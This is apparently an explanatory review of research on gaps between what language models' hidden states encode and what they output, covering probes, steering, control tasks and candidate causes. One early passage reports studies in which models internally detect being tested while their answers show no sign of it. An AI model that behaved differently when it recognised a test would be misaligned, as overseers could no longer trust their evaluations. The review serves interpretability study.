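# Do gaps between what language models represent and what they say come from training or from architecture?

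## What the gap is and what could cause it

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and puts out a word. Researchers can train a small classifier on the intermediate numbers, called activations, and the classifier sometimes picks the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. The representation-output gap is the difference between how well a classifier can decode a property from the activations and how well the model's output expresses it. Some researchers suspect that the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but others have found the same kind of gap in models that never had such training.

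In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct. But BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. Yet a linear classifier on the model's activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first among the same candidates with a score of 0.465, "Volvo" second with 0.080, and "BMW" fifth with 0.024. The six candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The classifier ranked the right answer higher in all eight pairs, while the model's own probabilities did so in only three.

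The property can also be something about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models separate test prompts from ordinary conversation, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it was being tested. The property can also be the accuracy of the model's own answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in the activations that tracks whether an answer is accurate is almost at a right angle to the direction that tracks the model's stated confidence.

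### From the question to the word

The model cuts the question about the bus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. Every layer updates the vector at each position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last of these layers, a single linear map called the output layer turns the hidden state at the final position into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

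A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that reads a model's hidden states as it runs and leaves the model unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues appended each candidate answer to the question and used a probe, trained on other questions, to estimate from the resulting hidden state whether the answer was correct. The probe's task was easier than the model's, because the probe only had to score a given answer, while the model had to produce one. For a fairer comparison, they also prompted the model to judge whether a given candidate was true. By that score, "Volvo Buses" rose to 0.980, level with the wrong answer "BMW Group", and five of the eight pairs were ranked correctly. Part of the gap on this question therefore comes from the difference between recognising an answer and producing it.

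Steering changes the hidden state that a probe reads. The experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden state at one layer and lets the remaining layers run on the result. For the bus question, the experimenter would push the hidden state from the "BMW" side towards the "Volvo" side and see whether the answer changes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) steered models on a simpler task. The prompt assigns an action word to each of several names, then asks for the word assigned to one of them. When the probe disagreed with the model's answer, they steered towards the probe's choice, and accuracy rose on all eight models they tried, by 0.168 on average. They distinguish models that lack the information and need someone to supply it from models that hold it without using it, which may be repairable while they run.

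A good probe does not guarantee a good steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it.

Information about the right answer can only shrink on the way from the final hidden state to the word. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write Z for the correct answer, R for the final hidden state, S for the logits of the candidate answers and Ẑ for the candidate with the highest logit. Then

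H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal observer. The answer can drop out between the hidden state and the logits, or between the logits and the chosen word. Their example of the latter is very small. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the hidden state hold Z exactly, and let the model compute a logit of 0 for class zero and Z − 2 for class one. The logit for class one is then −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always answers "zero". Half of its answers are wrong and a probe on the hidden state corrects every one of them. Yet anyone who looks at the logit for class one can correct them just as well, because the output layer has passed everything on.

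### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text and becomes a base model. A base model continues text but follows requests poorly. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of rhetorical devices such as analogy, Gemma-2 base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions.

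All training after that is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to those judgements and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program confirms are correct, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through some or all of these stages. The developers of OLMo-2-7B published checkpoints (saved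 copies of the weights) for the base model and for the model after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so Ravulapalli and Chadha could apply the same test to all four. When a developer publishes only the base model and the finished assistant, outsiders cannot separate the effects of the stages.

In their standard form, all these stages score the model on the tokens it outputs. None sets a target for the hidden states, so a stage can improve the answers while leaving the hidden states mostly unchanged. RLVR seems to have done this in OLMo-2-1B. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the model over 13 checkpoints on school mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the accuracy of a probe for reasoning mistakes stayed about the same. At the start, the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems when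 given 256 tries at each, so it could already solve most of the problems it later got right on the first try.

### Four candidate causes

Gekhman and colleagues applied the same procedure to three instruction-tuned models and found an average relative gap of 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. They name training data, training methods and architecture as likely reasons for the difference, and leave it to future work to determine which are responsible. The test itself could also produce or inflate the gap, which makes four possible causes.

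Pretraining is the earliest possible cause. The next-token objective rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If the training text mentions the BMW B58 engine far more often than the B58 bus, pretraining will favour "BMW" after "B58", even in a model whose hidden states separate the bus from the engine. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reported mismatches between probes and answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models without post-training. In its example, a model answered yes when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe on its hidden states indicated no.

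The argument that post-training causes the gap starts with what human raters like. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe the worry that preference tuning, by rewarding fluent, confident and agreeable answers, could pull a model's answers away from what it has computed. Their own results largely fail to support this. Some tuned models do give worse answers than their base models. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.880 on a test of factual recall and the tuned version scored 0.59. The study interprets this as the tuned model having forgotten facts. If so, there is no gap, because the hidden states no longer contain those facts. But if they still do, tuning has opened a large gap, and the answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

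Post-training can also narrow the gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined whether a model can report a concept that experimenters injected into its hidden states by steering. The circuit behind such reports was absent in the base model, and the experiments suggest that DPO-style preference training builds it.

One architectural feature that could cause the gap is depth. If the right answer takes shape only in a late layer, few layers remain to act on it. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, can test this idea. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, found that more loops narrow the gap, but partly because the knowledge in the hidden states gets worse, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters store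 almost the same amount of knowledge. Depth is therefore more likely to explain how well a model uses what it has stored than how much it stores.

State size is another architectural feature that could cause a gap. A standard transformer can attend to every earlier token, while a state-space model such as Mamba compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state and may lose details. The output layer may also be unable to convey everything in the last hidden state.

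The last possible cause is the way the gap is measured. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the answers scored 0.500 and a probe on the hidden states scored 0.964. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887 without a probe. The "yes" logit was always higher, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, so most of the apparent gap lay between the logits and the final answer. The failure is real for anyone using the model, but a researcher who compared only the probe with the answers would have looked for its cause deep in the network instead of at the decision threshold.

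A probe can also compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recovered the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even where the model had answered wrongly, but it raises the possibility that the probes had learned to add the numbers in the question themselves.

The table sets out what each cause predicts if it acts alone.

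| Candidate cause | Base model | Its instruction-tuned version | Another architecture, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective and data | Gap present | Gap remains unless tuning repairs it | Gap of similar size |
| Post-training | Little or no gap | Gap appears or grows, and its size depends on the tuning recipe | Little or no gap before tuning, a gap after the same tuning |
| Architecture | Gap present | Gap remains under every tuning recipe | Gap changes in size or disappears |
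| Measurement | Gap present under the flawed test | Gap shifts with the prompt format and the scoring | Gap present under the same test; a better test shrinks it everywhere |

### Why a gap in the base model does not settle the matter

The pretraining and architecture explanations make nearly the same predictions in the first two columns. A gap in a base model is evidence against post-training being the only cause, but it cannot show that architecture is responsible, because a base model has already had most of its training. An untrained network with random weights cannot serve as a control, because it has learned no facts that its output could fail to express.

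Training can widen the gap without any change in architecture. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a public research model, on matching names with words. Over pretraining, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 0.610. The gap grew by about 0.18 with every tenfold increase in training steps. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same series, the gap showed no clear growth, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. Training therefore opened the gap only in the model large enough to represent the answer.

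To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to change the network and keep the training fixed. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared attention models with state-space models matched for data, tokenizer and scale. Both types failed equally often to recall facts without help, but the state-space models were less likely to repeat a false statement planted in the prompt. This suggests that architecture can affect one kind of error without affecting another. However, the comparison measured the models' answers, not what they represent, so a lower error rate doesn't establish that the gap is smaller.

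A "base model" may already have been trained on instruction data. *From Geometry to Behavior* divides base models by what their pretraining data contained. The Gemma-2 base models have a direction for a rhetorical device, but steering along it hardly changes the output. Steering has some effect in the Qwen-2.5 base models, which the paper attributes to instruction data mixed into pretraining. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B has much the same gap on questions about cause and effect as its tuned relatives. That result is evidence against preference tuning as the sole source of the gap. It is weaker evidence against imitation of instruction data as a source, because this base model may already have been trained on such data.

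Measurement effects can be hard to separate from any of the other causes. Villuri and colleagues also tested base versions of their models. The 0.6B base model already had a strong bias towards answering yes, so preference tuning did not create the bias, and the 4B base model had almost none. They could not determine whether tuning worsens the small model's bias, because the tuned version performed badly with the prompt format that suits the base version, and a difference between the two could come from the training or the format.

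The cause of the gap determines what to fix when a model's output looks dishonest. If preference tuning taught the model to sound sure, the developer should change the preference data or the objective. If the network cannot carry the information to its output, better preference data will help little and the architecture has to change. If the test is at fault, the model may not need retraining. A gap is also weak evidence that a model intends to deceive. *Cognitive Dissonance* attributes many mismatches to the probe and the answer drawing on different pathways through the network. For the small Qwen model that always said yes, Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by shifting the decision threshold by one fitted number, without changing the weights.

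## Measuring the gap with probes

Researchers measure the gap by scoring a probe and the model's own output on the same questions and subtracting one score from the other. Both scores depend on the researchers' choices, some of which can exaggerate a gap or create one.

### The procedure

Researchers start with a property whose correct value they know for every item. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a user's request would require of an assistant that can use tools. Each request has three labels: whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs an outside source, but it doesn't need a calculation or change anything. The three labels make eight classes of equal size, so random guessing would get all three labels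 right 12.5% of the time.

The labels need checking too. Gekhman and colleagues found that exact string matching identified only 19% to 40% of the correct answers in their samples, depending on the type of question, because a right answer can take many forms. They instead used a language model from another family as the judge, and checked it against 1,080 answers they had labelled by hand. Villuri and colleagues report that labels from simple automatic rules can produce a false probe signal, which persists even when the probe is applied to new data.

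Next, the researcher puts every request into the same prompt template and records the hidden states. Choo and colleagues used the model's standard chat template and saved the hidden state at each layer for the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If the template varied between items, a probe could detect the template instead of the property.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes

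p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the probability that the label applies, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p comes out high for training items that have the label and low for the others. Choo and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each label at each layer, using 1,600 requests. They chose the best layer for each label on another 160 requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, these were layers 14, 7 and 16. They then tested the chosen probes on 920 new requests.

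The three sets must not overlap because a probe can memorise its training data. In one check by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe classified 99.9% of its training answers correctly but only 64.0% of the test answers, where guessing gives 50%. A random split may not be enough if it puts related items in different sets. Choo and colleagues therefore kept all new requests about the same scenario in one set, and Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and products in their test questions out of the training questions.

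The last step is to score the model's output on the same test items. Choo and colleagues gave each model the definitions of the labels and four worked examples, then asked it to label the request. Llama got all three labels right for 68.0% of the requests, compared with 94.0% for the probes, a gap of 26.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23.4 to 28.6). On three other models the gap ranged from 25.3 to 38.2 points. The confidence interval is too far from zero for the gap to be due to luck in the choice of test requests, but it doesn't measure whether the comparison was fair.

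### Which token to probe

Each token in a reply has its own hidden states. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's free-form reply was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The paper measures the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct reply above a random incorrect one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC was 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the reply and 0.85 for one at the last token of the answer.

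The probe's position also limits what it can detect. A probe at the end of the question scored 0.76, but it uses a hidden state computed before the reply. It can indicate whether the model is likely to get the question right, but if the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question in different samples, the probe can't tell them apart.

The measured gap also depends on which output tokens are used. A common way to score confidence without a probe is to take the lowest logit among the tokens of the reply. On the same trivia questions, this method scored 0.63 over the whole reply and 0.75 over the answer tokens alone. The best probe therefore leads by 0.22 when the whole reply is used, but by only 0.10 when the answer tokens are used.

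### Which output to score

The simplest measure of what a model says is its greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. Many users see this answer, but it can only be right or wrong, so it hides any preference too weak to change it. This happened with the small Qwen model that always answered yes. When Villuri and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits did.

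Answer probabilities keep more of the information. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Each factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Taking the nth root corrects for length, but it can also make the ranking worse.

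A third option is to sample many answers. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 per question from three models. On average, the greedy answer was right for 21.2% of questions, the most frequent answer for 22.0%, and the answer that the probe scored highest for 23.7%. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of questions. If a model "can say" an answer when it produces it at least once in 1,000 attempts, then the models can say the right answer to far more questions than the probe's choice gets right. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, though.

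The last method is to prompt the model to judge a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the option "correct", and this was the best of their three output scores for every model and every type of question. They also tried asking the model for a numerical confidence score, but this worked poorly in early tests, so the gap would have looked larger if they had relied on it.

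The Volvo bus question shows how much the choice can matter. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs. The relative gap in the table is the probe's score minus the output's score, divided by the output's score.

| Output measure | Pairs ranked correctly | Relative gap to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 300% |
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 | 167% |
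| Prompted judgement of each answer | 5 of 8 | 60% |

The model, the question and the probe are the same in every row.

### Scoring one question by its pairs of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a question as the share of such pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (right answers × wrong answers).

A tie counts as a failure. The same formula works for the probe and for any output measure, so their scores are directly comparable. K is similar to AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. A general bias towards saying yes therefore doesn't affect it, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

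Suppose a model has five candidate answers to "What is the capital of France?", two right and three wrong. The rankings below are invented.

| Rank | By the model's probability | By the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris (right) | Lyon (wrong) |
| 2 | Lyon (wrong) | Paris (right) |
| 3 | Marseille (wrong) | The city of Paris (right) |
| 4 | London (wrong) | Marseille (wrong) |
| 5 | The city of Paris (right) | London (wrong) |

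Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs. In the model's ranking, "Paris" beats all three wrong answers and "The city of Paris" beats none, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. In the probe's ranking, each right answer beats Marseille and London but loses to Lyon, so K is 4/6, or 0.67. The relative gap is 33%. Yet the model's top answer is right and the probe's is wrong, so anyone who replaced the model's answer with the probe's choice would do worse. K rewards a ranking that recognises every phrasing of the right answer, which is not the same as putting a right answer first. (Gekhman and colleagues discuss the same two rankings in their appendix but divide by ten, the number of pairs of any kind among five answers. Under their own definition the divisor is six.)

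They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal computations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a margin too large to be chance. They tested about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The probe had the higher average K in all 12 combinations of model and subject. The relative gap averaged 40% across the three models, and Mistral's was 48%, between Gemma's and Llama's. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

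Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since a better probe might find more knowledge. But the gap could also be smaller than they report, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score and they tried three. A better prompt for judging answers, for example, could shrink the gap.

Their strictest test concerns answers that the model never gives. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to each of these lists by hand and ran the probe again. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. With m distinct wrong answers, a random ranking puts the added answer first with probability 1/(m + 1), which is not small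 when the model repeats the same few mistakes.

The test does count against a simpler explanation, that the probe learned only to tell likely answers from unlikely ones. It could have learned this because the right answers in its training data were the model's own greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness. But such a probe would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom of the list.

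### Three kinds of disagreement

An average gap doesn't show how the model and the probe differ on individual questions. *Cognitive Dissonance* compares the probability the model gives to the right answer with the probability the probe gives it. The paper divides each probability range into thirds, so the model and the probe can each be classed as confidently wrong, unsure or confidently right.

In what the paper calls confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The probe may do slightly better on such questions, but mainly because it is less confident. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. On the question about Sting, for example, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gave "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. The paper takes the word "deception" from earlier studies and makes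 no claim about intentions. In the remaining kind, heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.

The paper tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, GPT-J's probe was 62.5% accurate and its output was 61.8% accurate. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probes also made many errors there. The output's 50.4% is about what guessing between true and false would give, and the paper considers it likely that a better prompt exists for CREAK. The clearest sign of "deception" therefore comes from the dataset where the model's output was measured least well.

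Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the model's own probabilities were reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ. The output also had information that the probe missed. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, higher than either alone. Adding the output would not have helped if the probe had captured all the model's information and the output had only lost part of it.

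### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a test for how much of a probe's score could come from the probe's own learning. Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so it could have got most of its score by memorising. At similar accuracy on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, which is one reason gap studies usually use linear probes.

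*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hidden states that identify each word clearly could make even random labels easy to learn. One probe the paper tested scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

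A control for a gap study should preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The paper therefore trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels still did better in all 50 comparisons, by 0.284 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B.

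Another control tests whether the information is specific to the model being studied. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains one probe on a model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states, then uses both to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first may be using information that other models also have, such as how hard the question is. However, models often get the same questions right, so the second probe can do well by predicting its own model's success, which can hide knowledge that only the first model has.

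### Chance levels and the choice of layer

The score a probe would get by guessing depends on the task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes scored about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18 on three tasks with different numbers and frequencies of labels. An accuracy of 0.45 would be worse than guessing on the first task but far better on the other two. The scoring method can also raise the chance level. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on, they counted a reversed signal as a success by taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This score can't fall below 0.5, so random predictions will usually score slightly above 0.5.

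Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the probe's score as well. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe on each layer guesses at random on 200 yes-or-no test items. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 probes would score about 57% on average. The inflation is smaller in a real model because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but it grows if the researcher also searches over tokens. Choo et al., Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. all avoided this problem by choosing layers on separate data. Researchers rarely do a similar search over prompts to improve the model's output, and testing 32 layers but only one prompt gives the probe more chances to score well.

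### A trained probe against an untrained prompt

Choo and colleagues checked the 26-point gap between the probe and Llama's own answers by training classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without access to the models. The best classifier, which counted short sequences of words and letters, got all three labels right for 86.0% of the test requests, 18 points above Llama's own answers and 8 below the probe. So a classifier can close more than two thirds of the gap without reading any hidden states.

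Much of this gap probably arises because the probe learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while Llama's prompt had only four. Some labels also depend on conventions that are hard to learn from four examples. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously wants to book one. The prompt stated that rule, and the gap for that label was only 1.2 points, compared with 18.5 points for whether a request needs an outside source. The joint score also makes the gap look larger, because one wrong label fails the whole request.

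The hidden states seem to hold information that the words alone don't. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the figure the user wants. Llama's probes got 60.5% of these fully right, while the classifiers trained on text got between 35.9% and 38.6%. But the probes scored more than 30 points lower than on the ordinary test set, so they must have relied partly on surface wording. Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the model's own four-shot answers only on the ordinary test set, so the size of the gap on the misleading requests is unknown. They acknowledge that the probe and the prompt had different kinds of access, and that the models might express the same labels under other prompts or after training.

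A fairer comparison would also train the model's output on the examples used to train the probe. *Cognitive Dissonance* did this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe was more accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it tests what the model can learn to say rather than what it could already say. A smaller change is to fit only a decision threshold. Villuri and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85% to 94% this way, and found that examples in the prompt help mostly by making the same correction.

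The study by Gekhman and colleagues does better against the text-only control. Classifiers given only the words of the question and answer scored between 50.2% and 50.7%, which is chance, and classifiers given averaged word vectors did no better. Their probe's score of 64.0% must therefore come from the model's processing of the text. But the training was still unequal, since the probe was trained on 2,000 questions and the model had no such training for its prompted judgements. These results don't show how much of the 40% gap would remain if the judgements had the same training.

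### Whether the probe reads truth

Even a well-controlled probe may detect something other than truth. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but few were much higher than those of the best measure based on logits, so they are weak evidence for a general truth signal. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require the same skill, such as answering factual questions or common-sense reasoning. They conclude that models have several signals for correctness, each tied to a skill. On tasks that require a different skill, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, the transferred probes did no better than the logits. When a probe fails on a new kind of task, the model may still represent which answers are correct, but in a different direction. Shared skills don't explain every result, since probes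 trained on trivia also worked on mathematics, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that probes detect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there. Both answers rely on the same kind of recall. When the model knows nothing about a person and makes up a birthplace, it has little to recall, and its hidden states look different.

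To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject of the question, such as Obama's name, and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Probes on the last token of Llama 3 8B separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. On Mistral the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. The error types in Orgad and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Their probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions on which a model gives many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising those on which it keeps repeating the same mistake.

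This distinction matters for measuring the gap because most test sets mix the two kinds of error. Only 16% of Llama's errors in this sample were associated. A probe could score well on the whole set by detecting that the model has nothing to recall, which indicates doubt rather than knowledge of the right answer. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, which people may ask about most.

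But the gap remains despite this objection. The probability that Llama gave to its own answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than guessing, on associated ones. The probe beat it by 0.07 on unassociated errors and by 0.20 on associated ones. For Mistral, the probe's leads were 0.03 and 0.17. The hidden states hold only a weak signal about associated errors, but the answer probability holds none. This again compares a trained probe with an untrained score, so part of the probe's lead may come from its training.

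Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. If the question is about Obama, a probe that detects only the model's familiarity with him can't rank "Honolulu" and "Chicago", because that familiarity is the same for both answers. But a probe could still favour whichever city is more strongly associated with his name. A useful test would therefore include wrong answers that are strongly associated with the subject and report their results separately.

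## Testing with steering whether the output uses the representation

A probe can find a property in a hidden state that the rest of the network does not use. The probe can put weight on any of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state, and later layers may respond to different ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this mismatch on a counting task in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the last layer, probes accurately decoded the number of objects from the patches that showed them, but replacing the hidden states at those patches did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the same kind of patch did change the count, even though probes recovered little about it there.

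Researchers therefore test whether the output uses a property by changing the hidden state and checking what happens to the output.

### The intervention

To steer a model, the experimenter chooses a layer and a token position and replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + α‖h‖u,

where u is a direction (a vector of length 1), ‖h‖ is the length of h and α is the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state itself. Some studies leave out ‖h‖, which makes α an absolute length. Strengths are then hard to compare, because hidden states are much longer in some models than in others.

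The steering direction is usually either a difference of means or the weights w of a trained probe. The difference of means is the average hidden state of items that have the property minus the average for items that lack it. When the model has to choose among several answers, the direction runs from the answer it gave towards a target answer.

A related test removes the direction instead of adding it:

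h′ = h − (h·u)u.

This is called ablation. If the model depends on what lies along u, its behaviour should change when that component is gone.

### Controls

Steering far enough in any direction will change some answers, and a few will become right by luck. The basic control is therefore to steer in a random direction by the same amount. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models on matching names with words, random directions corrected between 2% and 18% of the errors.

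Repeating an intervention with a wrong target tests whether its content matters. In one variant, Ravulapalli and colleagues restated the probe's answer in the prompt instead of steering, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.205 across six models. Restating a wrong word in the same format lowered accuracy by 0.096. When Ravulapalli and Chadha later ran the same check on Python programs, wrong content also repaired errors, so they could not attribute the repairs to the value the probe had decoded.

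The experimenter also has to count the correct answers that steering makes wrong. In the eight-model test, steering towards the probe's answer preserved between 64% and 97% of the correct answers, depending on the model.

When steering has no effect, researchers need to check that the method could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) required in advance that steering at the answer position be able to change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion from its steering experiment. The baseline can also hide an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe decoded the truth perfectly, but steering did nothing. The unsteered model never answered truthfully in the condition tested, so the experiment could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease. The steering was also weak, since the added vectors were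 at most 8.6% of the typical length of the hidden state.

Steering towards the true answer shows the most that steering at the chosen layer could achieve with any target. In the eight-model test, it corrected every error in some models but only 18% of errors in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so a better probe would not have helped much in that model.

### Repairing errors in Pythia-1.4B

Ravulapalli and Chadha applied these tests to checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B from different points in pretraining. They used the same name-matching task, with six names in each prompt. They steered at strength 0.5 towards the true answer, towards the probe's answer and in a random direction. The table shows how many errors each type of steering corrected, out of 400 test prompts.

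| Training step | Errors before steering | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the last checkpoint, steering towards the true answer corrected 89% of the errors, and steering towards the probe's answer corrected 64%. Steering with a random vector of the same length corrected 8%, so most of the effect came from the direction. Steering towards the probe's answer needs no answer key, so it could be used on all 400 prompts, where it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

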